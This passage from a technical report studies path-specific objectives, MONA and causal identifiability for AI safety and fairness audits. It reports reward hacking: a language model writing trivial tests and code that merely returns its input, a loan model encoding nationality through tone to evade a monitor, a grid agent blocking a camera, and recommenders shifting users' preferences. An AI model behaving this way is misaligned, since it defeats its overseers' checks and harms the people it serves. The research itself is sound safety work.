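Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but opens the short path. The person's position is the delicate state, and the path-specific objective scores each action as though the person stayed where they are.

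| Agent | Behaviour | Actual return | Return with an 11-point penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but adapts after accidents | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column shows the "oracle" return, which uses a penalty that the designers of a real system might not know how to write. The path-specific agent has the highest oracle return, although it was trained without such a penalty.

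The agent still takes the person's position into account. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. But it does not protect the person. With these rewards and no penalty for delay, barging and then taking the long path also scores 1 under the objective, so the agent has no reason to avoid barging. If it did barge, the short path would then be open.

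The second experiment used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, which had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks picked articles and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and users became more interested in the topics the networks showed them. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best, which favoured networks that made their users more predictable.

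Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty through good service. They calculated each network's selection score as if preferences were at a baseline. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would have developed under random recommendations. Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy by Krueger and colleagues, which moves networks between groups of users, reduced the drift at first but increased it by the end.

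The simulated users' preferences drifted under every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users always became more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, since an accurate network repeatedly shows users the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing preferences, but accurate recommendations still changed them.

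### Harm without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, which means that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but withstands clumsy or rough handling. The simulated users' preferences were not stable. The transit reviewers' taste might not be either, since reviewers who see a hundred showpiece designs may come to like showpieces even if the AI gains nothing from the change. Proving that a state is stable seems much harder than proving that it is unstable, which can take only one example.

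The distinction resembles the everyday one between intending an outcome and merely causing it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say roughly that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an intention under exactly the same condition as an instrumental control incentive. A path-specific objective can therefore stop an agent from intending to change the delicate state, but it does not stop the agent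 from changing that state as a side effect.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a broader definition for this reason. They say an objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy makes that person's preferences develop differently than if the AI had done nothing. They give the example of an AI trained only to act as randomly as possible. It has no instrumental control incentive on anybody's preferences, because preferences don't affect how random its actions are. But if random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, the AI becomes more likely to shift them as it gets better at its task.

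They also analyse an objective that they consider similar to the path-specific one. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI's influence. In one example, a recommender can serve news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases users more at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. An ordinary agent that looks far enough ahead serves news until the last step, because disillusioned users give it less reward. The modified objective scores every step as though the user had never become disillusioned, so the agent serves clickbait every time. Ignoring the agent's effect on the user's state of mind removes its incentive to look after the user as well as its incentive to manipulate them.

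Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. Without an AI's influence, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. An AI that scores its actions by that ambition pushes him to become a poet, and he hates being one.

The objection is sound, and Farquhar and colleagues had conceded that their agents may change the delicate state as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule that forbids the AI to alter the natural course of a person's preferences at all, but in most of their examples it permits the AI only to do nothing. A path-specific objective at least stops training from searching for ways to exploit the delicate state. That may be enough for a well-isolated reward program, but it is clearly not enough for a recommender whose ordinary work changes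 its users.

### Cutting off the future

Designers can also remove instrumental control incentives without naming a delicate variable or simulating a baseline. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this by making the agent ignore all rewards after its current step. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

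r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer can see.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a strategy that its designers would not want and that takes at least two steps. The theorem behind it uses the same graphical test as the path-specific objective. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has instrumental control incentives on the current state, the current reward and every later state and reward. A MONA agent has them only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. It has none on later states and rewards because no path runs from them to anything it is trained to maximise. Because it still has an incentive on the approval, it gains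 by making a human overseer think well of a bad action.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests even if they covered very little. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that did sort the list. It earned less reward in training but did much better on a separate set of thorough tests.

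Another experiment closely resembles the knowledge problem. The model read a loan application, wrote a summary without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that Welsh applicants always deserved a loan and English applicants never did, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with the right answer 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality.

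With ordinary training, the model learned to use the forbidden pathway, which runs from nationality through the summary to the decision. Its average reward rose above 0.4, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, much as developers could swap the transit AI's log, and the model's performance fell sharply.

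With MONA, the model's reward stayed near 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made almost no difference. The summary-writing step was no longer rewarded for a correct decision later, so training did not encourage the model to pass the information on. The model still read the nationality every time, so MONA kept the fact from influencing the decision without hiding it, where a monitor that looked for mentions of it had failed. MONA worked because the fact only became useful at a later step. If the transit AI exploits what its log reveals about the reviewers, and the reviewers judge the design immediately, the whole process takes one step and there is no later reward for MONA to remove.

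The result also depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model (one no longer being trained) make the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The summary writer again learned to signal nationality through tone, which swayed the frozen model. Using this score as the approval had restored the route from the summary through the decision to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

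That restriction limits what an agent can learn. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an agent that needed their approval would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. They also did not claim that it rules out multi-step hacking. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step is rewarded immediately, or carry out a hack because of a character it acquired in another part of its training.

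Carroll and colleagues add that shortening an agent's view of the future does not always reduce its influence on people. In one of their examples, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist reduces a recommender's reward at first and benefits it only from the third step, so a short-sighted agent would not do it. By contrast, only a short-sighted agent prefers clickbait. Under MONA, the overseer's approval would have to account for the later effects that the agent ignores, so the overseer would need to know what clickbait does to users.

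In the third MONA experiment, an agent in a small grid world earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can hack this setup by blocking the camera with one box and then collecting the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original result using data the MONA team had released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. The MONA team had also started three runs from an agent that always hacked, and MONA training removed this behaviour with similar results each time.

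The approval in those runs was perfect because it was computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have avoided hacking only because they had learned so little.

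## When can the effect along a pathway be worked out from data?

Some path-specific effects are exactly defined but can't be measured, however much data developers have. For example, developers may be unable to work out how much the reviewers' taste changes a design along a particular path, even if the causal diagram is right and no two of its variables share a hidden cause. Hidden common causes create further difficulties.

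An effect is identifiable if the data and the diagram together fix its value, meaning that it has the same value in every causal model that could have generated the data (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, 2022). The data may be observations, such as records of past panels, briefs, logs and designs, or the results of experiments, in which the developers set some variables and see what happens to the rest. If there are no hidden causes and the records contain every relevant combination of values, observations alone identify the total effect of any variable on any other. Experiments can supply missing combinations. If the log always agrees with the brief, for example, the developers can't learn from the records how the AI behaves when the two disagree, but they can edit the log and find out.

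In the simplest transit diagram, where taste affects the brief and the log separately, the effect through the brief is identifiable too. The developers need the average design when the brief comes from showpiece reviewers (R = 1) and the log from plain-service reviewers (R = 0). They can piece it together from ordinary records:

E[D(B(1), L(0))] = Σ E[D | B = b, L = l] P(B = b | R = 1) P(L = l | R = 0),

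summed over all values b and l. Suppose that 80% of briefs from showpiece reviewers ask for showpieces, against 10% from plain-service reviewers, and that 20% of logs from plain-service reviewers show approvals of showpieces. If the AI still follows D = 2B + 3L + 4BL, the average is 2(0.8) + 3(0.2) + 4(0.8)(0.2) = 2.84 showpiece stations. With both documents from plain-service reviewers it is 0.88, so the effect through the brief is 1.96 stations. No project with this mixture of documents needs to have existed.

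### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues found the exact condition under which such a calculation becomes impossible. Suppose an analyst knows the result of every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram, and blocks some of the arrows between a cause X and an outcome Y. The effect along the remaining routes "cannot be identified if and only if there exists a node W", other than X, for which:

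1. an unblocked directed path leads from X to W;
2. an unblocked directed path leads from W to Y; and
3. a blocked directed path leads from W to Y.

A path is blocked if it contains a blocked arrow. Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it behaves as though X had different values along two paths, like a witness who changes her story. If there are no hidden causes, the effect is identifiable exactly when the diagram contains no recanting witness. A recanting witness also makes the effect unidentifiable when there are hidden causes.

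Their proof also gives a way to check a diagram by hand. If every arrow out of a variable is blocked, the analyst can block the arrows into it instead without changing the effect. She repeats this step, dropping any block that becomes redundant, so that the blocks move back towards the cause. The effect is identifiable exactly when all the blocks end up on arrows that leave the cause.

In the AZT example, suppose doctors ask how the drug would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. This blocks the arrow from painkillers to survival. Painkillers have no other outgoing arrow, so the block moves back to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, and then to the arrow from AZT to headaches. That arrow starts at AZT, the cause, so the effect is identifiable. The doctors can average survival with AZT across headache levels, weighting each level by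 how common it is without AZT.

The question about antibiotics has no such answer. The block moves from the arrow between antibiotics and survival to the arrow between pneumonia and antibiotics. It can't move further because pneumonia, the recanting witness, also affects survival directly, and that arrow is open. In the calculation, patients who catch pneumonia only because of AZT get no antibiotics, so the doctors have to know how many such patients there are. Suppose a trial finds pneumonia in 30% of patients who take AZT and 10% of those who don't. If AZT never prevents pneumonia, 20% of patients catch it only because of the drug. But if AZT protects all the patients who would otherwise have caught it, the figure is 30%. Each patient in the trial either takes AZT or doesn't, so the doctors can't tell from the trial which figure is right.

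The same problem can arise in the transit project when the office files every brief in the log, which adds an arrow from B to L. The developers had to decide whether the AI may learn the reviewers' wishes from the log's copy of the brief, and their choice also determines whether the effect can be calculated from data. If the AI may learn them this way, the developers block only the arrow from taste to the log, and the effect is identifiable because that arrow leaves the cause. If it may not, they block the arrow from the log to the design. The brief then becomes a recanting witness, because it can still affect the design when the AI reads it directly but not through the log.

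The effect through the log alone, R → L → D, can still be identified from data under assumptions that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out for effects with this structure. The brief is held at its baseline both where the AI reads it and where the office files it, so the calculation uses only one version of the brief.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

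A small example proves that the trouble with the brief is real. Let the log be nothing but a copy of the brief, so that L = B unless somebody tampers with it. Let the AI design a showpiece if the brief and the log disagree and a plain station if they agree, which is written D = B xor L. A fair coin, U, decides which of two officials drafts the brief, and nobody records the result. Consider two models:

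- **Model 1:** B = U. One official always asks for plain service and the other always asks for showpieces.
- **Model 2:** B = U xor R. One official asks for whatever the panel likes and the other asks for the opposite.

In both models, half the briefs are for showpieces, whichever panel is in charge. If the developers choose the panel or the brief, the log still matches the brief and the design is plain. If they fix the log, the design depends on whether the brief matches the log, so the design is a showpiece half the time under either panel. If they fix both the brief and the log, the design depends only on the AI's own rule, which is the same in both models. Every experiment on R, B, L and D therefore gives the same results in both models.

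If we block the arrow from the brief to the log, with R = 0 as the baseline, the AI reads the brief that the showpiece panel would produce, while the log holds the brief that the plain-service panel would have produced for the same project.

| Model | Coin U | Brief under R = 0 | Brief under R = 1 | Design with the arrow blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
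| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the baseline the design is always 0, so the effect of taste is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. The developers cannot determine which model is right from any experiment on these variables.

In the first model, taste doesn't affect the brief, so someone might object to drawing an arrow from R to B. The models Avin and colleagues use avoid this objection by replacing the coin with three equally likely outcomes. In the transit example, two thirds of briefs would ask for showpieces under R = 0 and one third under R = 1, in both models. But in one model every brief would change if the panel changed, and in the other only a third would. With the same AI, the effects are 1 and 1/3, respectively.

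Extra assumptions can make the effect calculable. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. If D = 2B + 3L, the average design depends only on the average brief and the average log, so it doesn't matter how two versions of one project's brief are related. Analysts can also rule out some responses. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) separates trials that somebody could run from quantities that no trial can measure, and gives the assumption that a treatment harms nobody as a way to determine one of those quantities. The developers might similarly assume that a showpiece panel never turns a showpiece brief into a plain one, though this amounts to assuming that the contrarian official doesn't exist. Since half the briefs ask for showpieces under either panel, it would follow that no brief ever changes, and Model 1 would be right.

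Another approach is to change the definition of the effect. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) replaces one of the witness's two versions with a "recanting twin", essentially a fresh draw from the values the witness takes under the same setting of the cause. The resulting effects can be identified from data. They equal the usual ones when there is no recanting witness, but according to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, they can differ when there is one, and it is unclear whether they still rank the routes in the same order. In the coin example, a freshly drawn brief in the log has a 50% chance of disagreeing with the brief the AI reads, whichever panel wrote the brief the AI reads. The effect through the brief the AI reads is then 0 in both models, although the original effect in Model 2 is 1 for every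 project. The new effect therefore seems a poor substitute for the original in a safety rule about individual designs.

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes another definition, under which the effect can be identified from data despite a recanting witness. The paper's objection to the usual definition is that adding an observed variable to a diagram can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable, when more information ought to help. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if the added variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, the diagram without it left out a common cause and the earlier calculation was not justified.

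The developers can still test the strictest rule, under which swapping the log must never change the design, and they would find that the AI breaks it in both models. The recanting witness problem arises only when a rule refers to the log that other reviewers would have left for this particular project. The developers need that log if the AI is to keep using the record of engineering faults.

### Independence between worlds

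Even the calculation for the simplest diagram, which has no recanting witness, requires an assumption that no experiment can check. The calculation multiplies the probability of a brief under showpiece reviewers by the probability of a log under plain-service reviewers. This is correct only if B(1) and L(0) are independent, meaning that knowing the brief a project would get from the showpiece panel would not help predict the log it would get from the plain-service panel. This assumption is called cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to incompatible situations. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* points out that it is easy to overlook because structural causal models with independent background factors imply it.

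Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, use two imaginary studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, to show how it can fail. In the first study, researchers assign the drug at random. Because the drug can provoke an immune reaction that damages the eyes, they also provide a clinic that treats the reaction. In the second, they observe people from the same area who can buy the drug in local shops but have no clinic. Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care, which affects who uses the clinic in the first study and who takes the drug in the second.

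Within either study, then, this inclination never affects both whether people take the drug and what happens to their sight afterwards. It would affect both if people had the clinic but took the drug only if they would have bought it themselves, and a formula like the one for the transit project generally gives the wrong answer for that case. Robins and colleagues show that even a trial that randomised both the study and the drug would not reveal the problem.

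The transit project could have the same flaw. Suppose a senior clerk drafts the briefs for showpiece panels and compiles the logs for plain-service panels, while a junior clerk compiles the logs for showpiece panels and drafts the briefs for plain-service panels. For each project, each clerk favours showpieces or plain service with equal probability, independently of the other, and writes accordingly. Under either panel, different clerks write the brief and the log, so the two are independent. But the senior clerk writes both the brief under R = 1 and the log under R = 0, so these always agree. With D = 2B + 3L + 4BL, the formula gives an average of 3.5 showpiece stations, but the true average is 4.5 (nine stations half the time and none the other half).

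To check cross-world independence directly in the ivermectin case, researchers would have to observe whether a person takes the drug in one study, then start over with the same person in the other. Robins and colleagues say this is usually impossible, except in the rare cases where a valid cross-over trial is feasible. AI developers can rerun their system, but they can't restore a panel of reviewers to the state they were in before the system wrote a brief.

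De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that analysts should make such assumptions openly. De Lara separates what experiments can test from a further layer that analysts choose rather than estimate. In the coin example, experiments show that half the briefs under each panel are for showpieces. Analysts then choose how the two briefs for one project are related. The effect is 0 if they choose "always the same", 1 if they choose "always opposite", and averages 1/2 if they choose "independent". Stating the choice openly is more honest than hiding it in the equations, but it means an AI could pass or fail an audit because of an assumption the auditor chose.

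### Splitting the cause into parts

Robins and colleagues prefer to replace the untestable quantity with an experiment that somebody could run. Their main example starts from a trial that helps smokers quit. Researchers want to know how much of smoking's effect on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. The usual definition requires them to imagine people who smoke but have the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers.

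Suppose instead that smoking has two parts, nicotine (N) and everything else in a cigarette (O). Nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and the other components do not affect blood pressure. The imaginary smokers correspond to people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, with N = 0 and O = 1. Existing data contain only smokers, with N = O = 1, and non-smokers, with N = O = 0, but the formula predicts the heart attack rate for people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can test the prediction by giving them to a random sample of people.

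In the ivermectin example, the equivalent experiment would offer the clinic to people who buy the drug for themselves. It would measure the effect directly, so researchers would not have to assume cross-world independence.

Splitting the cause does not remove a recanting witness, though. Robins and colleagues prove that, without hidden causes, outcomes in the mixed groups can be predicted from existing data if and only if no variable is directly affected by both parts. Suppose smoking also affects a third variable that influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. If only nicotine affects this variable, or only the other components do, we can predict the heart attack rate of people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, but the formula is different in each case. If both affect it, we cannot predict the rate from the data. A trial with all four combinations of N and O would measure the rate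 directly and could help to decide among these theories. But it would not recover the original effect through blood pressure, because the third variable would need its smoking value for one of its two influences and its non-smoking value for the other, and no cigarette can produce both values in the same person.

For the transit developers, the two parts of the cause could be the taste of the people who write the brief and the taste of the people who judge the past proposals in the log. Normally these are the same people. To separate the two parts, the developers could ask a showpiece panel to write the brief and a plain-service panel to judge the past proposals, then give the AI both documents. Over many projects, they would observe the average of D(B(1), L(0)) directly. With the two clerks from the earlier example, that average would be 4.5, the true figure.

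To do this, the developers need two panels that differ in taste and in little else, and they have to pay the second one to review old proposals. The panel that writes the brief must not have seen the other panel's verdicts, or its part of the cause would also carry the influence of the log. The developers must also be able to assign "taste" to the two jobs separately. That is realistic for a project office, but much less so for an AI that learned about its reviewers from millions of documents.

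If the office also files the brief in the log, the mixed project gives an answer only for the lenient rule, under which the AI may learn from the filed copy. An answer for the strict rule requires giving the AI one version of the brief and filing another. Some systems allow this. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, challenge the common belief that physical experiments can never sample from a counterfactual distribution. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input at the same time. They require analysts to state which of these manipulations are possible, because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even when an experimenter cannot produce it.

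Documents are easy to manipulate in this way, since a clerk can file one brief and hand the AI another. Finding the right brief to file is harder. The strict rule requires the one that plain-service reviewers would have written for this project, with every background factor unchanged. A second panel can work from the same budget and map, but if chance affects the drafting, as the coin did, the second panel's brief is a new random draw, and the developers again have something like a recanting twin.

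### Objectives that cover several steps

For the same reason, experiments cannot identify the effects in Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives beyond a single time step. The recanting witness here is the rest of the environment after the agent's first action.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one article today and more tomorrow and, as in the earlier simulation, her preferences are delicate but her loyalty isn't. Whether she comes back tomorrow affects how many articles she clicks on, and the objective should count this effect. Coming back also exposes her to more articles, which shape her preferences and so her later clicks, and the objective should ignore this effect. Her return must therefore depend on the article she actually saw when calculating the first effect, and on the default article when calculating the second.

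The company can show each article to a random half of users and measure what share return after each one. It can't learn whether a particular user who came back would also have come back after seeing the other article. With only one step, this problem disappears because her return can't affect later preferences, but the designers still have to assume independence between worlds.

In a simulator, the designers can run the same user twice with the same random numbers, once with each article, and compare the results. (Developers can do something similar with routes inside a trained network, since it is also a program with known functions.) But the results describe the simulator, and testing it against data, however thoroughly, does not show that its counterfactuals are right. For example, one programmer might write B = U for the transit brief and another B = U xor R. Both simulators would match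 every experiment on real panels, yet they would give path-specific effects of 0 and 1.

This may matter less for training than for auditing. The estimates that Farquhar and colleagues substitute for the true baseline, even if inaccurate, remove the agent's incentive to influence preferences, though an error can still make the agent recommend the wrong things. An auditor needs an accurate estimate, because she is trying to measure how much of a deployed recommender's success comes from changing its users' preferences.

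## What do unobserved common causes do to the specification?

Even if the developers draw every arrow in the diagram correctly, they may leave out an unmeasured common cause of two of its variables, called an unobserved confounder. The confounder does not change which pathway is forbidden, but it can badly distort an auditor's estimate of how much influence travels along that pathway.

### A hidden cause of the log and the design

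Suppose the reviewers tell the AI what they want in a conversation instead of a brief, so that the permitted pathway is a direct arrow from their taste, R, to the design, D. The forbidden pathway still runs through the log, L. Here L is the number of showpiece approvals in the log and D is the number of showpiece stations in the design, both relative to the average for a city of that size. Let H be the number of grand stations that the city built in its last boom, also relative to the average. The auditor has no record of H. After a boom, the log contains more approvals. The AI also sees a map of existing stations, and it adds fewer showpieces where there are already many:

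- L = R + H + ε
- D = 2R + L − 2H

H and ε are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Changing R from 0 to 1 adds two showpiece stations through the conversation and one through the log.

The auditor fits a regression of D on R and L. Among projects with the same panel, each extra approval in the log comes with an average of half a unit more H, because H and ε contribute equally to the variation in L. Half a unit of H removes one station, which cancels the station that the approval adds. The regression therefore gives D = 3R, with a coefficient of zero on the log. The total effect is correct, but the auditor attributes all of it to the permitted pathway and concludes that the forbidden one has no effect. More data would not help. If H and ε follow normal distributions, an AI that ignored the log, and whose designs varied around 3R by chance with variance 2, would produce the same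 records.

The auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Let H now be the number of tourists, which raises both the number of approvals in the log and the number of showpieces in the design, and let the AI ignore the log, so that D = 3R + 2H. The regression gives D = 2R + L, and the auditor wrongly accuses the AI of taking one station from the log.

Developers who can swap the log avoid both mistakes, because a swapped log no longer depends on H. They find an effect of one station per approval in the first case and no effect in the second. The risk of these mistakes is greatest when an auditor has only records, or when the AI absorbed the log in training and nobody can swap it.

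### Where the hidden cause acts

A hidden cause can also link the reviewers' taste to the log. Suppose only wealthy cities appoint showpiece panels, and a wealthy city's log contains two extra showpiece approvals whoever sits on the panel. If taste itself adds one approval, the logs of the two kinds of panel differ by three, and the auditor estimates the effect along the forbidden pathway at three times its true size. Swapping logs would not correct this, because the auditor is wrong about which log the other panel would have left. Assigning panels to cities at random would solve the problem.

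Random assignment doesn't help when the hidden cause H links the log to the design, because H still affects both whichever panel a city gets. Medical and social trials have the same weakness when they measure a mediator without controlling it. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, study such trials when some participants also fail to follow their assigned treatment, and can give only a range for the direct and indirect effects.

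The problem is worse if the cause affects the confounder, which makes the confounder a recanting witness. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) points out that independence between worlds then fails whether or not the confounder is measured. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) replaces each person's own mediator value with a random draw, much as the recanting twin replaces a witness. These effects still have a clear meaning when the confounder is unmeasured, but they do not add up to the total effect.

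### Pulse oximeters and two linked mediators

A hidden cause of two mediators can undermine the specification even if it doesn't directly affect the outcome. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* assumes there is no such cause. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin, so a patient's true level can be below 88% while the device shows a safer number. The study examines how much this affects Black patients' chances of being put on a ventilator and how long they stay on it.

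In its diagram, race affects two groups of mediators. V contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate reading from arterial blood, and the difference between them. W contains other measurements taken after admission, such as temperature, breathing rate and lactate, and it can affect V. The study compares the outcome for Black patients with the outcome they would have if their oxygen readings responded as a white patient's would, while everything else stayed the same. With x₁ for Black, x₀ for white, and Z for age, sex and earlier illness, the second quantity is

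E[Y(x₁, V(x₀, W(x₁)))] = Σ E[Y | x₁, w, v, z] P(v | x₀, w, z) P(w | x₁, z) P(z).

The formula assigns Black patients with measurements w the oxygen readings of white patients with the same w and the same background. Suppose that unrecorded lung damage affects both breathing rate and oxygen, and that race affects breathing rate in some other way. White and Black patients with the same breathing rate would then differ in lung damage, so the formula would assign the wrong readings. The study's appendix shows that no other formula can fix this, because the calculation would need the joint distribution of W under one race and V under the other, which the data do not determine.

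The researchers used 37,222 admissions from eICU, a database of intensive care units across the United States, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, which covers one Boston hospital. They included only stays of at least 24 hours with an oximeter and an arterial reading taken within five minutes of each other.

| Effect through oxygen readings, Black patients relative to white | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
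| Share put on a ventilator, in percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Time on the ventilator, in hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on who gets a ventilator is tiny, but the effect on duration is larger, especially in Boston. The study also found that leaving out W, as earlier research had done, could exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

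The 95% intervals in brackets are narrow, but they account only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates would be inaccurate if W and V had a hidden common cause. Such a cause seems likely in intensive care, since the illness that brought a patient in can affect almost everything the staff measure, and the study adjusts only for age, sex and two summary scores of health before admission. The effect also reflects more than the device's error, because V includes the patient's true oxygen level.

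### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis tests a conclusion by calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn it. The method goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

In the building-boom example, the auditor found no effect through the log. Let ρ be the correlation between everything other than taste that affects the log and everything other than taste and the log that affects the design. Given her data, the true effect along the forbidden pathway is

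−ρ / √(1 − ρ²).

The effect is 0.1 stations if ρ = −0.1, about half a station if ρ = −0.45, and one station if ρ = −0.71, the actual value in the example. If the developers tolerate at most half a station in either direction, the AI passes only if they can rule out correlations stronger than about 0.45. They can't do this from the records, so they have to ask someone who knows how cities and their logs come about.

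Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this idea to predictions about law students. They built a predictor that was counterfactually fair with respect to race, assuming that no hidden cause linked students' earlier grades to their admission test scores. They then refitted the causal model with a correlation between the unexplained parts of the grades and the scores, and measured how much changing a student's race in the refitted model would change the predictions. An auditor can repeat this for every correlation up to some limit, or search for the smallest correlation that produces a chosen, unacceptable level of unfairness. With more than two linked variables, the worst case may not have every correlation at its limit, so the method searches for it numerically.

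Unfairness rose quickly at small correlations and then levelled off, both for the law students and in a survey of British health service staff. At every level of confounding, it stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which did not use race. However, Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor, not by the same counterfactual test, which weakens the comparison. Their experiments covered the total effect of race, and they only sketched an extension to particular pathways.

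In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) treat direct and indirect effects separately. They use a number Γ to limit how strong the confounding from a hidden cause can be, where Γ = 1 means no confounding. If a group makes up half the population and Γ = 2, each value of the hidden cause may be between two thirds and four thirds as common in that group as it would be if people were assigned to the group at random. From this limit they calculate the largest and smallest possible effect along each route, then train a predictor to be accurate while keeping the worst case within a tolerance.

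In a simulation with a hidden cause of the protected attribute and the outcome, the possible direct effect of an ordinary model ranged from 0.06 to 0.14. A model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes still had a direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06, and the robust model reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.01. But the guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and developers have to choose Γ from outside knowledge or rules of thumb. Schröder and colleagues also consider only hidden causes that affect the protected attribute. Their method would not have caught the building boom, which affected the log and the design but not the panel's taste.

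### Reporting a range

An auditor who doesn't want to guess the strength of a hidden cause can report every effect consistent with the data, an approach called partial identification. *PC-Fairness* does this with response-function variables, which sort cases by how they would respond to their causes.

The last arrow of the forbidden pathway runs from the log to the design. If each of these can favour either showpieces or plain service, then every project belongs to one of four types, whatever the background factors are: the design follows the log, contradicts it, is always a showpiece, or is always plain. The records narrow down each project's type but don't settle it.

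| Log | Design | Share of projects | Possible types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showpiece | Showpiece | 40% | Follows the log, or always a showpiece |
| Showpiece | Plain | 10% | Contradicts the log, or always plain |
| Plain | Showpiece | 20% | Contradicts the log, or always a showpiece |
| Plain | Plain | 30% | Follows the log, or always plain |

The average effect of the log is the share of projects that follow it minus the share that contradict it. The effect is at most 0.7, when 40% + 30% follow the log and none contradict it, and at least −0.3, when none follow it and 10% + 20% contradict it. If the auditor could assume that the log and the design had no common cause, they could calculate the effect exactly, as 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

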